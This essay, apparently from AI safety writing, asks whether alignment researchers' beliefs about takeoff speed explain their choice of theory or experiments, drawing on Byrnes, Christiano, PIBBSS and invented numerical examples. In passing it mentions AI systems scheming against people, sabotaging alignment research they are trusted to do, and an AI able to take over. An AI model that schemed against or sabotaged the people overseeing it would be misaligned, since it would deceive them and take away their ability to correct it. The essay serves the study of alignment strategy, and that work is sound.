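Replying to Shlegeris in 2022, Steven Byrnes argued that theory would be worth doing now even if a slow takeoff were certain. He reasoned that nobody knows how many calendar years the research will take, and that ideas then spread slowly to the people who need them.

Suppose a theory takes 10 years to develop and another 4 to reach AI developers, and human-level AI is 12 years away.

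| Invented example | Takeoff ends | Theory in use if work starts now | Theory in use if work starts when takeoff does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff of 3 years | Year 15 | Year 14, in time | Year 26, too late |
| Takeoff of 1 month | Year 12 | Year 14, too late | Year 26, too late |

With these numbers, theory helps only if takeoff is slow and someone has already started, which is the opposite of what the common account assumes. The argument is weaker if AI systems can do most of the 10 years' work during takeoff. It is also weaker if the theory would take only 5 years, because a theorist who began today would then finish in time at either speed.

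### Byrnes's own view

In his review of 2025, *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes says he expects "very fast takeoffs", so his own agenda and takeoff view match. He thinks superintelligence will come from a learning algorithm like the one in the human brain, which nobody yet understands. He guesses that once this kind of AI does anything that looks relevant to AGI, reaching superintelligence will take at most about 30 person-years of further research. He puts the calendar time at two years or less, and thinks it might happen within a single training run.

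Byrnes's agenda is to work out how to align such an AI. He expects its developers to use reinforcement learning, so they will need a reward function, the part of the program that scores how well things are going. Trial and error will help them only until the first critical try, so he wants them to find a tested body of ideas in the literature by then. One of his two broad plans is to work out how human instincts such as compassion operate and build something similar into the reward function.

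He expects a fast takeoff and does theory, so he fits the common account. But this is weak evidence that his takeoff view caused his choice, because he had already argued for theory in a slow takeoff. His belief that a new algorithm will replace language models may also have caused both his takeoff view and his choice of research, which would make it a confounder.

We can separate the two beliefs by changing one at a time. If he came to expect a brain-like AI to improve gradually over ten years, his research on reward functions would still be useful. If he decided instead that language models would reach superintelligence within a month, his agenda would lose most of its purpose, even though he would expect just as fast a takeoff.

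Byrnes also believes that alignment is very hard. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that this kind of AI will scheme against people unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough. That belief would be a reason to work on theory at any takeoff speed.

Funding probably didn't determine his agenda. He says the main threat he works on has been the same since 2019, when he wrote about AI safety as a hobby, and his current funder began supporting him only in August 2022. He also didn't simply choose the work he found easiest. In 2025 he turned from neuroscience to the alignment problem itself, although he found neuroscience much easier and more satisfying, and he compared the year's research to wading through waist-deep mud.

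His takeoff beliefs did lead him to drop one project. In 2025 he planned to write about a world with several competing superintelligences, but his notes left him confused. By then he had also written out his case for a fast takeoff and had become more confident that a single superintelligence would dominate, so he decided the project was probably irrelevant. A study that recorded only his overall agenda would have missed this effect.

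### Hedging across a group

Byrnes gives two answers when people ask why he doesn't work on language models. His "undiplomatic" answer is that he guesses the models will stop improving before they reach AGI. His "diplomatic" answer is that nobody knows what form AGI will take, so different researchers should prepare for different forms, and far fewer people are preparing for brain-like AGI.

Someone who disagreed with him about language models could still accept the diplomatic answer and do the same work. By the same reasoning, a field can contain many mismatches even if all its members agree about takeoff speed. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of a fast takeoff at 20%, and each doubling of the number who prepare for a scenario adds the same amount to the chance of success in it. The best division is then 20 preparing for a fast takeoff and 80 for a slow one, in proportion to the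 probabilities. If everyone's estimate rose to 40%, another 20 should switch to preparing for a fast takeoff.

The 20 researchers who prepare for a fast takeoff all think it unlikely. If they are the 20 with the best mathematical training, a survey would find that training predicts agendas perfectly and takeoff beliefs don't predict them at all, even though the shared takeoff belief determined how many people did each kind of work. A single researcher can show a similar mismatch by working on a scenario they think unlikely because their work would have more leverage there.

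### Theory for use after a pause

*Why I funded PIBBSS* makes a case for agent foundations that doesn't require a fast takeoff either. The case depends on AI progress stalling, or on a halt during which AI systems try to solve alignment.

An invented example shows how theory could help people supervise those AI systems. The systems write 1,000 proposals for aligning a superintelligence, of which 10 are sound. Human reviewers accept 9 of the 10 but wrongly accept 10% of the other 990, so only about 8% of the accepted proposals are sound (9 of 108). If a better theory cut that 10% to 1%, nearly half of the accepted proposals would be sound (9 of about 19).

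One participant thought the value of this depends on how quickly people lose the ability to judge ideas more advanced than their own. If they lose it when the ideas are only slightly more advanced, theory from before the halt may not help them much. Byrnes is pessimistic for another reason. He thinks a brain-like AI able to do useful alignment research could invent superintelligence much more easily, so people would not have long to use its help safely. The fast takeoff he expects removes one of the main reasons to do theory now, though it makes other reasons more urgent.

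The researcher who led PIBBSS's 2024 fellowship said fundamental work on minds and learning would be valuable in many scenarios, and "not just in world dominated by an 'intelligence explosion'". He thought such work benefits greatly from contact with experiments and would probably inform research on current AI. Researchers with this approach are hard to classify as either theorists or experimentalists.

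Another participant doubted that new sciences begin with quick feedback from existing systems, and asked whether Darwin, Carnot or Shannon had relied on it. PIBBSS's research director answered that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon hadn't benefited from the industrial technology of their day. They were arguing about how science progresses, and people could take either side whatever they believed about takeoff.

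### Experiments before a fast takeoff

It is harder to document the opposite mismatch, in which a researcher has publicly forecast a takeoff of months but runs alignment experiments on current models. Neither the Google DeepMind safety plan nor the interviews by Field and colleagues contain a clear example.

The position is coherent, because people expect a fast takeoff for different reasons. Byrnes contrasts his view with *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors in which AI also transforms the world over months. In that scenario, superintelligence takes millions of person-years of research, which AI systems descended from language models do very quickly. Byrnes expects a new algorithm to need almost no further research.

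Experiments on current models are much more useful in the *AI 2027* scenario. If AI systems did two million person-years of research in six months, people couldn't check most of it, so developers would need to know beforehand whether the systems were likely to sabotage it. A researcher who expects such a takeoff therefore has good reason to test today's models for sabotage, even though she expects little time for experiments once it begins.

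Another approach is to predict what the first AI able to take over will be like. *My research agenda and work* calls this a neglected third option. Its author expects developers to add continuous learning and better control of long tasks to language models, and studies the alignment problems those additions would create. This choice of agenda depends mainly on the author's view of what dangerous AI will look like. The work involves neither experiments on today's models nor proofs about idealised agents, so a survey with only those two categories would misclassify it.

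### Which mismatches count against the link

Most of the mismatches refute only the simple version of the link, in which researchers work on the takeoff they expect, doing theory if they expect it to be fast and experiments if they expect it to be slow. They do not refute the broader claim that researchers would often have chosen different work if they had held a different belief about takeoff.

| Explanation | Example | Simple form | Broader form |
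|---|---|---|---|
| Different meanings of takeoff | Christiano's slow takeoff could end in months | Refuted | Survives, since the final months may still influence his choice |
| Leverage | A researcher who prepares for a fast takeoff she thinks unlikely | Refuted | Supported, because a low enough probability would change her work |
| Hedging across a group | 20 of 100 researchers who prepare for a fast takeoff | Refuted | Supported for the group, though skills may decide who does what |
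| Alignment difficulty | John Wentworth, and the MIRI contributor who isn't committed to fast takeoff | Refuted | Fails for them, unless takeoff affects how hard they think alignment is |
| Skill or preferred method | Christiano's quick refutations on paper | Refuted | Fails for him if he would have done the same at any speed |

Christiano is the strongest case against the broader form. He moved from experiments to theory while defending the same view of takeoff, and the reasons he gave for the move apply at any takeoff speed. But he also thought a final phase of months was possible, and nobody seems to have asked him whether he would have founded ARC if he had ruled that out. Byrnes also counts against the broader form because, although his agenda matches his forecast, he would probably have chosen it even with a different forecast.

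A few cases like these can refute a claim about every researcher, but they can't show how common mismatches are. Well-known researchers write more about their reasons than most people, and some are well known because they combine views that rarely go together. Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of people in AI safety expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. He once scrolled past 20 posts on the Alignment Forum before finding one that neither studied language models nor assumed they would reach superintelligence.

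If he is even roughly right, theorists who expect smooth progress should be easy to find, even if takeoff views and agendas are strongly linked. Suppose 950 of 1,000 researchers expect smooth progress and 10% of them do theory, while the other 50 expect a sudden jump and 90% of them do theory. Researchers who expect a jump are then nine times as likely to be theorists, but 95 of the 140 theorists, about two thirds, expect smooth progress.
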